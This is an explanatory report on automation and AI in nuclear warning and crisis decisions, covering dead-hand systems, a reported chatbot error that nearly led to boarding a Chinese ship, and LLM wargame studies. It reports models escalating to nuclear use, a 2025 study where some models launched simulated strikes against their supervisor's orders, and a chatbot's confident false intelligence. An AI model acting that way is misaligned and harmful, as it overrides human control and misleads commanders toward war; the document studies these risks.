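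Their participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. President Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against Britain or other European countries if NATO attacks his forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version he keeps control of the decision to launch, while in the other artificial intelligence launches automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence has confirmed the order.

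| Sample | Design | Perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO attacked | Willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, September 2023 | Each person read one version | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Lower with automation; 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% without automation |
| About 1,060 members of the British public, February 2024 | Each person read one version, without the sentences stating whether Putin or a computer had the final say | Higher with automation | Lower, but the difference was not statistically significant |
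| 117 British Members of Parliament, October 2024 | Each person read both versions, in random order | About 39% in both versions | Support for defying it about 9 points lower with automation |

In the first experiment, automation also raised the perceived chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 points. It did not significantly change how threatening Russia seemed, or support for military spending and nuclear disarmament. The MPs did not think an accident was significantly more likely with automation, which makes it harder to explain why they were more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the MPs may have felt less certain about their estimates, or thought retreat would be easier to justify to voters.

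The results suggest only that automation can make some people more willing to give in. The MPs' responses matter most because MPs are closest to real decisions, but only 117 took part, and some may have guessed the study's purpose because they saw both versions. Participants were also told that the system was definitely on. In a real crisis, the target government might suspect a bluff, and convincing it otherwise would be the hardest part.

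The hypothetical Russian system would be far more prone to error than Perimeter as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it. Perimeter waited for a nuclear explosion and a break in communications, whereas this system would launch on a report of NATO aircraft or missiles. A misclassified training flight could meet that condition. Speed and the absence of a person who might relent make the threat credible, but they would also remove the chance to correct the mistake. Fear of accidents could even help the government making the threat by giving its opponent another reason to back down.

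### Proposals for an American version

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own Dead Hand to deter a nuclear attack (articles cited in Schwartz and Horowitz 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*). They argue that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones could leave a President only a few minutes to respond, or destroy the command system before anyone gave an order. If an opponent knew that retaliation would follow anyway, it would have less reason to try such a strike.

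Opponents reply that nobody has real data on nuclear war with which to train or test such a system, that attackers might hack it, and that operators might trust it too readily. They also question whether it is needed. American submarines can already retaliate after a first strike, so the weak point is the possible loss of the people who would give the order. A country could address that with better communications or with predelegation. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast discussion, suggests that Russia needs an automated chain of command but the United States does not.

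The risks of the American system would depend on what triggered it. If it waited for nuclear explosions and the loss of the President, it would carry the same risks as Perimeter but might allow leaders to wait out a false alarm. If it responded to warning alone, it would remove the minutes in which officers recognised every false alarm of 1979 and 1980. Because the argument for automation starts from a lack of time, it can easily become an argument for responding to warning alone.

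### What is public in 2026

Governments say more about who may order a nuclear launch than about how the procedure changes with the alert level. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, only the US President can order a launch, without needing anyone's agreement, and launch under attack remains an option. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for any use of nuclear weapons, as War on the Rocks notes. A provision of the defence act for 2025 calls for the same, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*.

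China may be moving towards faster launch procedures. The Pentagon reported in 2024 that China was shifting towards launch on warning, according to the encyclopedia article *Launch on warning*. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but Chinese military writing suggests that launching while an attack is in flight would be consistent with that promise. Under launch on warning, the accuracy of China's warning sensors matters much more than it did when its forces expected to absorb a strike before responding. In November 2024 China and the United States agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls this agreement "a valuable first step".

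According to Schwartz and Horowitz, Britain and France have also made some public commitment to human control, but Russia has not. British submarines carry sealed letters in which the Prime Minister tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, a form of predelegation whose contents are secret. A 2022 North Korean law provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the nuclear command system, but it does not specify whether a machine or an officer would carry out the strike. India and Pakistan have published little about how their launch procedures would change in a crisis.

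A promise to keep a human in the loop would not rule out most of these arrangements, since Eisenhower's commanders and the official in Perimeter's bunker were human. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that governments have no agreed definition of "human in the loop". The promise would prevent a computer from launching by itself, but it would not ensure that the person deciding had reliable information or could contact anyone able to correct a mistake.

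## Language models and learned classifiers as sources of warning and advice

A program with no authority can still lead an armed force to act, because commanders depend on the information it gives them. A learned classifier derives its rules from labelled examples, whereas programmers wrote Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile by hand. A language model, the technology behind chatbots, learns from large amounts of text and writes answers to requests, called prompts. These programs can fill three roles.

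| Role | What goes in | What comes out | How an error reaches someone with wider authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sensor data | Radar tracks, satellite images, heat signals | A label such as "missile", usually with a confidence score | The label appears on a crew's display and may determine which rules of engagement apply |
| Writing or summarising intelligence | Intercepted messages, shipping records, news, older reports | A written claim or summary | Commanders who never see the raw material raise the threat level or order an operation |
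| Recommending a response | A description of the situation, often with a list of options | A recommended action with reasons | A commander already permitted to act approves it, with little time to question it |

According to Fudan University, American forces used the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps select targets, for strikes in the 2026 war with Iran. OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* describes US Marines in the Pacific who used generative AI to sort foreign intelligence and warn their superiors of local threats. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a 2023 promotional video by the software company Palantir in which a language model gives battle advice in a chat window beside aerial footage of a tank.

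A wrong label usually concerns one object, but a false intelligence report can raise the threat level and so change how crews treat everything around them. A bad recommendation can do harm even when all the facts behind it are correct.

### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed for CNN that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. Their sources were four unnamed people familiar with the incident. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) and Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarise the sequence that CNN described:

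1. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, which came from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again, to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.
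4. The military began preparing to intercept the ship.
5. Aircraft took off, and armed personnel prepared to board.
6. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and stopped.

Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes a passage in which two of the four sources described the boarding party. One of those two and a third source said that aircraft were in the air. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with finding the error, but CNN's own wording credits officials who looked into the analyst's report.

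CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon and the Pacific headquarters did not respond to its questions. It is also unclear whether wartime orders had made it easier to approve a boarding.

No machine had authority to act. Biddle (2026) points out in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the language model was under direct human supervision throughout. The analyst chose to trust its answer, and officers chose to act on the report. The war with Iran probably made them more willing to do so, because American aircraft and troops were already in the region and a cargo of nuclear components would have seemed far more urgent than in peacetime.

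The report's format also mattered. The second use of AI added no evidence, but it made a chatbot's answer look like work that trained analysts had checked. NORAD's test messages had caused similar confusion in June 1980 because they looked like real attack warnings.

A human analyst could also have misread the manifest, and the immediate failure was that nobody checked the claim before circulating it. AI made that failure easier by producing a confident answer and then a polished report with little effort. According to Schuler, the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI output. A Pentagon strategy from January 2026 aims to give three million military and civilian personnel access to leading AI models. AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reported that some senior officers had urged caution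 in May 2026.

One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", but that judgement depends on how China would have responded to a boarding. The error led to military preparations, but they ended before any confrontation, and no Chinese military reaction is known. Officials also had more time to recheck the evidence than a missile crew has, because a cargo ship is slow and forces can follow it.

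Three Democratic senators then asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to give inspectors general full access to investigate. Their letter, quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), also cites reports that an AI targeting platform used outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, Iran. The letter is not independent evidence of either failure.

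### Calm data and crisis conditions

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. About 80% of the contacts it rates 80% likely to be hostile should turn out to be hostile. A classifier that learned mostly from calm conditions can be well calibrated for years and then poorly calibrated in a crisis, because the number of attackers changes and harmless traffic behaves differently. For example, airliners divert, damaged aircraft return without working radios, and jamming corrupts signals.

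Suppose that half of all attackers approach a base on an unusual course with no transponder signal, and that in peacetime one harmless aircraft in 1,000 does the same. The pattern is 500 times as common among attackers as among harmless aircraft. If one aircraft in 10,000 is hostile, an aircraft that shows the pattern has about a 5% chance of being hostile. The classifier learns to give that score.

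In a crisis, one contact in 100 is hostile, but diversions and jamming cause one harmless aircraft in ten to show the pattern. The pattern is now only five times as common among attackers as among harmless aircraft, so the chance that an aircraft showing it is hostile is still about 5%. The old classifier gives the right answer only because its two errors happen to cancel out.

Now suppose its designers link it to the official threat level, so that it starts from the new figure of one in 100. It still treats the pattern as 500 times as common among attackers as among harmless aircraft, and therefore gives the aircraft an 83% chance of being hostile. The designers corrected for the greater danger but had no data on how harmless aircraft behave in a crisis, so the correction made the classifier much worse. The classifier can also miss attackers who learn to fly like airliners, because it will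 give them low scores.

Testing would reveal such problems only if there were enough attacks to test on. Harmless examples are plentiful in peacetime, but real attacks are rare. Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in Iraq in 2003. If a classifier had recognised all nine, its true miss rate could still be as high as 28% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% of attacks would take about 300 attacks with no misses.

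Engineers can add simulated attacks to the training data, but the classifier then learns what its designers expect an attack to look like. Simulated harmless data are also limited to what the designers expect. The designers of the Soviet warning satellites, for example, had apparently not allowed for the reflected sunlight that set off Petrov's alarm.

Predictions of war are even harder to check. According to Fortune (2024), the contractor Rhombus Power used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80% certainty. The company also claims to alert governments to imminent North Korean missile launches. Checking whether 80% was the right figure would require a record of many predictions, including those that failed, rather than one correct prediction.

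### How far people rely on AI advice

A poorly calibrated score would do less harm if people treated it with suspicion. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested whether they do in two experiments published in 2024, with more than 500 volunteers in total. In a simulated drone mission, the volunteers saw a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians and then had to remember how one of them had been marked. A robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire.

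The robot disagreed with the volunteers at random, yet they reversed their judgement in most of the cases where it did, and became considerably less accurate as a result. The images were hard to remember, so considering a second opinion made some sense, but the robot had given them no reason to think it was better at the task.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a larger experiment, also published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. If the same is true of soldiers and analysts, giving millions of people chatbots and brief training could put many of them in the group most likely to trust AI too much.

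Most of these participants were not military professionals, and the experimenters did not compare a calm setting with a tense one. The Patriot crews of 2003 show that trained operators can also trust a computer too much. Whether a higher threat level increases that trust is uncertain. Time pressure gives people less chance to question advice, but fear of a fatal mistake might make them more careful.

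### Language models in simulated crises

Most research on language models as advisers puts them in charge of imaginary countries, or asks them what a country should do, and measures how far they escalate. An influential early study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), eight simulated countries chose from 27 actions over 14 days, starting from a neutral situation, a cyberattack or an invasion. All five models escalated, and arms races developed even from the neutral start.

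Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, add that the models chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones, and that violent and nuclear actions were rare but sometimes came suddenly. They also describe a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

#### Deadlines and accidents

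In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides chose from 30 actions without seeing the other's choice. On Payne's scale, nuclear alerts and similar signals start at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and threats of a strategic nuclear strike at 850. All-out nuclear war is 1,000.

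Payne did not vary the alert level, but 12 games had a deadline and nine did not. This made a large difference to GPT-5.2.

| GPT-5.2's behaviour | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Median of its highest score in each game | 175 | 900 |
| Share of games in which it reached tactical nuclear use | 17% | 100% |
| Share of games won against other models | 0% | 75% |

Claude's median peak was about 850 with or without a deadline. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, such as a government fighting for survival, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario. The samples are also small. Against other models, GPT-5.2 played only four games without a deadline and eight with one.

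The simulation occasionally introduced an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more severe one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident replaced a less severe action. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. The accidents were destructive partly because the intended actions were already extreme. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually acted far below that level, so an accident would probably have done less damage.

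The models showed some restraint. Claude never started an all-out nuclear war, and Gemini deliberately chose one only once. But no model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing badly. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. Restraint also brought no advantage in these games, because opponents learned they could safely pressure a cautious GPT-5.2.

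#### Adding a threat to survival

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to varying the threat level. The researchers gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios and five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. Each scenario had a basic version and versions with added sentences stating that the country's survival was in danger and raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. The researchers asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers, including some on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

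When the added sentences mentioned a strategic nuclear strike, three models became more likely to choose a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The rise was 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change. The danger to survival always appeared together with the suggestion of a strike, so the experiment cannot show which caused the rise.

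All eight models chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. The country being advised affected the answers more than the added sentences did. Across the models, nuclear threats and nuclear use made up 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

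The models also gave inconsistent answers when asked the same question repeatedly. A model's five answers all matched on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An officer who asked once could not tell that the next answer might differ. Jensen and colleagues did not put the same questions to human experts, who might also have disagreed with one another.

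#### A losing position

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports a harsher test, in which nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected to win, without mentioning civilians or morality. A launch guaranteed victory. Touchent varied how well the country was doing and ran each condition 30 times. The table gives the launch rates for five of the models with English prompts.

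| Model | Losing badly | Level | Winning easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The other four models launched in at least 79% of runs in every position. Claude Opus went from never launching to launching nearly every time once its side was about to lose. This resembles posture-dependent authority in that the model used more force when its situation was more desperate. But the models had no ambiguous warning to interpret, so the test did not measure how they respond to false alarms.

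Small changes to the prompt also had large effects. Claude Sonnet launched in 40% of runs when its side was winning easily. Adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English raised the rate to 93%. When the instruction was to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%.

#### Do the prompts drive the results?

Sceptics can reasonably object that these experiments measure the prompts more than the models. GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies. It was passive in most of Payne's games without a deadline, launched every time in Touchent's English-language game, and chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* also supports the objection, because it repeated the wargame of Rivera and colleagues with two simple interventions that required no retraining, and escalation fell substantially.

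The objection is a good reason not to call any of these models warlike or peaceful in general. It also suggests that a military could get more cautious advice by writing careful prompts in advance. But officers in a real crisis would tell the model about the deadline, the danger to the country and the pressure to win. These were among the details that made several models more aggressive, so a model's caution in a calm test is weak evidence of how it would advise in an emergency.

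None of these studies gave a model the same uncertain warning at different alert levels, which would be the most direct test of whether a higher threat level changes how it interprets the evidence. *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game for language models, included an early-warning signal of a nuclear launch, but the signal did not go off in any recorded match. In all 46 matches with a launch, the losing side had no information that a weapon was on its way, so it is still unknown how the models would respond to a warning, true or false.

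### The debate over AI in nuclear warning

Supporters of AI in nuclear warning argue that software could check alarms faster and more thoroughly than people can, giving leaders better information and more time. Some past false alarms support this argument. In November 1979, NORAD's screens showed hundreds of missiles that no sensor had detected, and a program that compared the screens with the sensor data could have flagged the discrepancy at once. In 1995, Norway's notice of its rocket launch did not reach the Russian radar crews, but software could have matched the notice to the radar track.

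Faster analysis could save less time than it seems to. In Marsh's timeline for a missile from a nearby submarine, NORAD's assessment took only half a minute. Most of the delay came from waiting for radar to confirm the launch, and faster analysis cannot bring the missile into a radar's view sooner. A very good satellite classifier might persuade leaders to act without waiting for radar, but they would then lose the check from a second sensor that exposed earlier false alarms.

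Much of the useful checking does not need a learned classifier. Ordinary software can compare two missile counts or look up a launch notice, and engineers can test it completely. AI would add most where the evidence is messy, such as a faint heat signal or an unfamiliar flight path. Its reliability is also hardest to establish in those cases, because there are no examples of a real nuclear attack for it to learn from.

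Even a very accurate classifier could produce too many false alarms. In 1983, NORAD held about 3,500 conferences on detections that all turned out to be harmless. A classifier that labeled one in 1,000 of those detections as an attack would have raised three or four false alarms that year. If a separate check caught 99% of them, a false alarm would get through about every 28 years. But this estimate assumes that the two checks fail independently, and two classifiers trained on the same data may well make the same mistakes.

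Language models that summarise warnings create another danger. In June 1980, officers recognised the false alarm partly because different command posts had different numbers on their screens. A model that merged those numbers into one paragraph could remove the contradiction that helped expose the error. A summary that highlighted such contradictions could instead help officers, so the effect depends heavily on what designers instruct the model to do.

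Critics also doubt that leaders would use any time they gained to think. Payne cites James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, who argues that AI could destabilise deterrence by speeding up decisions and making the reasoning behind them harder to follow. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) reports a related point about the Chinese ship from Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University. Shen acknowledged that AI can speed up analysis and improve target identification, but warned that putting speed ahead of verification is risky.

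According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their list includes Russia, which Schwartz and Horowitz did not count. These promises do not cover the systems that supply information for those decisions. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's plan for a shared command network, which also covers nuclear command and communications, relies on AI to analyse incoming information.

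## How one side's error can raise the other side's alert

When one country's warning system gives a false alarm, its opponent sees only the precautions that follow, such as bombers taking off or ships leaving port. During a false alarm in June 1980, American bomber crews started their engines but stayed on the ground. The Yale political scientist Paul Bracken estimates in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* that if the alarm had lasted a little longer, nearly a hundred B-52s would have flown to positions over the Arctic. Soviet officers watching them could not have known that a 46-cent chip had caused the alarm. Moving bombers off their bases protects them from a surprise attack, but a country planning its own attack would also move them. If the Soviet Union had raised its own alert in response, that would have seemed to confirm the false alarm.

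### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two rational opponents could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. In his example, a householder meets a burglar, and both have guns. Each would rather not shoot but might, for fear that the other will shoot first, and each knows the other is thinking the same way.

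The version of the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) assigns each side a payoff of 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, 0 for a simultaneous attack, and −0.5 for suffering a surprise attack. Each side also has a known chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or by accident.

If that chance is 20% on both sides, each expects 0.64 from holding back and 0.4 from attacking, so both hold back. If the chance is instead 80% for one side and 20% for the other, the safer side expects −0.14 from holding back and 0.1 from attacking, so it attacks. Its opponent can work this out and attacks too.

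With these values, the tipping point is a 50% chance. Below it, both sides can see that neither has a reason to strike first, so fear of the other's fear adds nothing. Above it, war is certain. To his surprise, Schelling found no gradual spiral between rational players who know the risks.

Each side's response can increase the other's alarm in the version of the model where both have imperfect warning systems, which might mistake a seagull for an attacking aircraft or an attacking aircraft for a seagull. A false alarm can lead a side to "retaliate" against an attack that never happened. When an attack seems more likely, a side lowers its decision threshold to avoid missing one, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its opponent sees the greater danger and lowers its own threshold, and the first side then lowers its threshold further.

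Whether the risk levels off depends on how strongly each side responds to the other. Suppose that when either side's chance of a mistaken attack rises by one percentage point, the other's rises by half a point. An initial rise of one point on one side then grows to about 1.3 points and stops. If each side responds with 0.9 of a point instead, the rise grows to about 5.3 points. The risk levels off only if the two sides' responses per point, multiplied together, come to less than 1.

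Schelling noted an exception. An opponent on high alert is harder to surprise, so attacking it by mistake would have worse consequences. It could therefore make sense to raise the threshold instead.

When the thresholds fall, both sides end up worse off than if they had agreed to keep them high. Schelling calculated that two sides equally likely to attack deliberately, and required to have identical warning systems, would do best with none at all. But neither side could check that the other was keeping its threshold high as agreed, because a threshold consists largely of instructions about how long to wait and what risks to accept. Schelling suggested that a rich country might gain by paying to improve its rival's warning system.

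The model leaves out the steps between a false alarm and war. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 led to telephone conferences, and the President would still have had to order an attack. Schelling's argument is therefore better evidence that fear can lower thresholds on both sides than that a false alarm is likely to start a war.

### Two warning systems joined into one

Bracken argued in the 1980s that American and Soviet nuclear forces had become "tightly coupled", meaning that a disturbance in one part quickly spread to the rest. A conventional army can lose a unit without endangering the whole, but a nuclear force has to react to a single enemy submarine because it might destroy the force's bombers or kill its leaders. Each side's satellites and listening posts also monitored the other's forces and warning systems, so Bracken considered the two arsenals in some ways a single system.

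His historical model was the summer of 1914, when European armies mobilised in response to one another. He compares their alerts to ratchets, which could move the countries towards war but not back. One reason, according to an essay on Bracken's work in The New York Review of Books, was that Russia's plans made it hard to mobilise only in part. Russia considered mobilising against Austria alone, which would have threatened Germany less, but the general in charge objected that a partial call-up would wreck the plans for a full one, and the Tsar approved full mobilisation. No sensor failure or misidentification was involved, so 1914 shows how one side's alert can raise another's, but not how an error can start the process.

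A closer example of misclassification comes from the night of 5 November 1956. Britain and France were attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal, Soviet troops were crushing an uprising in Hungary, and Moscow had just sent London and Paris a stern warning. Four reports then reached American commanders:

| Report | What had happened |
|---|---|
| Unidentified jets over Turkey | Radar had picked up a flock of swans |
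| A hundred Soviet fighters over Syria | A much smaller escort was bringing Syria's president home from Moscow |
| A British bomber shot down over Syria | The bomber had come down with a mechanical fault |
| A Soviet fleet passing through the Dardanelles | The fleet was on a long-scheduled exercise |

The Turkish air force went on alert because of the swans. According to Bracken, General Andrew Goodpaster at the White House reportedly feared that the reports might trigger NATO's war plan, which called for all-out nuclear strikes. The reports were unrelated, but they seemed more convincing because they arrived together.

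Bracken accepts that a single fault in peacetime is very unlikely to start a war, because many other checks remain. He worries about several errors happening during a crisis, after an alert has removed some of those checks.

In one of his own examples, a visible alert led the other side to pull back. In April 1978, two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American coast. Strategic Air Command raised the alert at several bomber bases and moved aircraft to other airfields, partly to show that it had noticed. The Soviets apparently detected this, and the submarines soon returned to their usual positions.

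### How far a chain runs

A simple calculation shows what separates a chain that dies out from one that keeps growing. Let R be the average number of further errors or hostile acts, by either side, that each one triggers. The original error triggers R more, those trigger R² more, and so on. When R is below 1, the expected total, including the original, is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The expected total is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. Small changes in R matter most near 1, where raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total to 20. When R is 1 or more, the expected total is infinite.

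These are averages, so an individual chain can die out early by chance even when R is above 1. If the number of further events each event triggers varies randomly around an average of 1.5 (a Poisson distribution), about 42% of chains still end. A few harmless errors therefore can't prove that R is low.

In the model, a radio warning and a missile launch count as equal events, and R stays constant. If systems gain authority as the alert level rises, R might be 0.5 on a quiet day and 1.2 once both sides have loosened their rules. A chain started by an error on a quiet day would then probably end soon, unless the error or something it triggered raised the alert level. R could also fall as the chain continues, because leaders start paying attention.

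### Two systems that copy each other

In the second model, two automated systems can each be at normal or raised alert. In every round, each system copies the other's posture from the previous round, but with probability p it makes an error and adopts the opposite posture.

Suppose both systems start at normal alert and system A goes to raised alert by mistake. In the next round, B copies A's raised alert while A copies B's normal one. They keep swapping levels until another error happens, which may return both to normal or put both on raised alert. The rule treats the two levels the same way, so in the long run each system spends half its time at raised alert, however small p is, as long as it is above zero.

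A very small p only delays this. If p is one in a million, it takes about 350,000 rounds for the chance that a system is at raised alert to reach 25%, halfway to its final value. That is about 950 years if the systems update once a day, but four days if they update once a second.

Now let each system forgive. When the other was at raised alert, it intends to stay at normal alert anyway with probability g. The long-run share of time at raised alert becomes:

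p / [1 − (1 − 2p)(1 − g)]

The table gives the results when p is 1%.

| Rule | Share of time at raised alert |
|---|---|
| Both copy exactly | 50% |
| Only one forgives, 10% of the time | About 14% for the forgiving system and 15% for the other |
| Both forgive 10% of the time | About 8.5% |
| Both forgive 50% of the time | About 2% |

The first model shows why a little forgiveness helps so much. The product (1 − 2p)(1 − g) acts like R, the strength with which one alert passes to the next. It is 0.98 when both systems copy exactly and 0.88 when both forgive 10% of the time, so the multiplier 1/(1 − R) drops from 50 to about 8.5. Most of the benefit remains when only one system forgives, because every alert has to pass through both.

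The 50% figure assumes that mistaken alerts and mistaken stand-downs are equally likely. If mistaken alerts were nine times as common, two exact copiers would spend 90% of their time at raised alert. The model also includes no real attacks, so forgiveness has no downside. In practice, a system that forgave 10% of the time would sometimes respond to a real threat a round late, and about once in a hundred times two rounds late. That delay might be acceptable against a mobilisation that takes days, but not against a missile that arrives in minutes. The model also leaves out people who might ask why the other side had moved.

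### October 1973

In October 1973 the Soviet leadership considered and rejected the copying rule. Egypt and Syria, which the Soviet Union armed, were at war with Israel, which the United States armed. By 24 October, Israeli forces had surrounded an Egyptian army despite a ceasefire. Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Richard Nixon proposing that Soviet and American troops enforce the ceasefire together, and warned that otherwise the Soviet Union might have to act alone.

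The Department of Defense's official history *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld* describes how American officials read the letter. They knew that seven Soviet airborne divisions had been on alert for days. The Soviet airlift of supplies to the Arab states had also stopped suddenly, which suggested that the aircraft were about to carry troops. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and six other officials met at about 10:40 p.m. while Nixon slept, and at 11:41 p.m. they put American forces worldwide on DEFCON 3. Strategic Air Command readied more than a thousand aircraft and raised the readiness of missile silos. The officials worried that the Soviets might not notice the alert quickly enough, so they also moved two aircraft carriers, recalled 75 B-52s from Guam and alerted an airborne division.

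The Soviet airborne divisions were on alert, but the Americans had probably misjudged what this meant. Brezhnev had added the threat himself as a bluff, and the Soviet Union had no serious plans to intervene. According to JTA's report on declassified CIA briefings, another reason for the American alert was intelligence that a Soviet ship was carrying nuclear weapons to Egypt.

Soviet intelligence detected the DEFCON 3 alert almost at once. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept*, by a Soviet Foreign Ministry official who attended, describes the Politburo's meeting the next morning. Brezhnev could not understand how the Americans had found a threat in his letter. Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, said, "We should have responded to mobilization with mobilization." Defence Minister Andrei Grechko wanted to call up 50,000 to 70,000 men. Then Brezhnev asked whether they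 could just not respond. "Nixon became too nervous; let us cool him down," he said, and most of the others welcomed the idea.

Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, also advised restraint in *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft* (1973). He thought the White House was exaggerating the danger, partly to distract the public from the Watergate scandal. He recommended a protest and a formal request for an explanation under a recent agreement on preventing nuclear war.

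The American alert therefore triggered no Soviet alert. According to the Foreign Ministry official, the main reason was that Soviet forces were unprepared for military action. Brezhnev was also about to address more than 3,000 delegates at a peace congress in Moscow. These reasons were specific to that week, and at least two powerful men had wanted to respond in kind. The Soviets also had hours to discuss their response. An automated system programmed with Andropov's rule would have raised the Soviet alert before the meeting began.

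Sometimes the other side may not react because it hasn't seen the alert. In October 1969, Nixon secretly put nuclear forces on alert, hoping to frighten Moscow into helping end the Vietnam War. The Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War* reports that the Soviets showed no concern and may not have noticed.

### Able Archer and the dispute over 1983

Brezhnev sent a letter of complaint about the false alarm of November 1979, but the Soviet military made no known move in response. The evidence from November 1983 is harder to judge. Six weeks after Petrov's false alarm, NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It used a new message format and simulated a move through the alert levels up to nuclear war. The KGB was already looking for signs of a surprise attack, and an exercise would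 have been good cover for one.

In the secret 1990 review that also described RYaN, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the danger had been serious. It reported that Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland had gone to higher readiness and that the Soviet military had stopped most routine flights, probably to have more aircraft available for combat. The board thought the United States may have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger".

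Sceptics make a strong case against this. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not believed war was imminent. Some senior Soviet officers later said they did not remember the exercise as alarming. The historian Simon Miles argues that Soviet forces were taking ordinary precautions during a large NATO exercise, and that later writers exaggerated the scare. Much of the alarming account comes from Oleg Gordievsky, who was in London and had little direct knowledge of what the Politburo believed.

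The two accounts partly concern different people. There is fairly good evidence that some Soviet air units prepared for war, but only weak evidence that the top leadership expected an attack. Local commanders can raise their units' readiness without their government fearing war, but the other side's sensors will pick up the aircraft either way.

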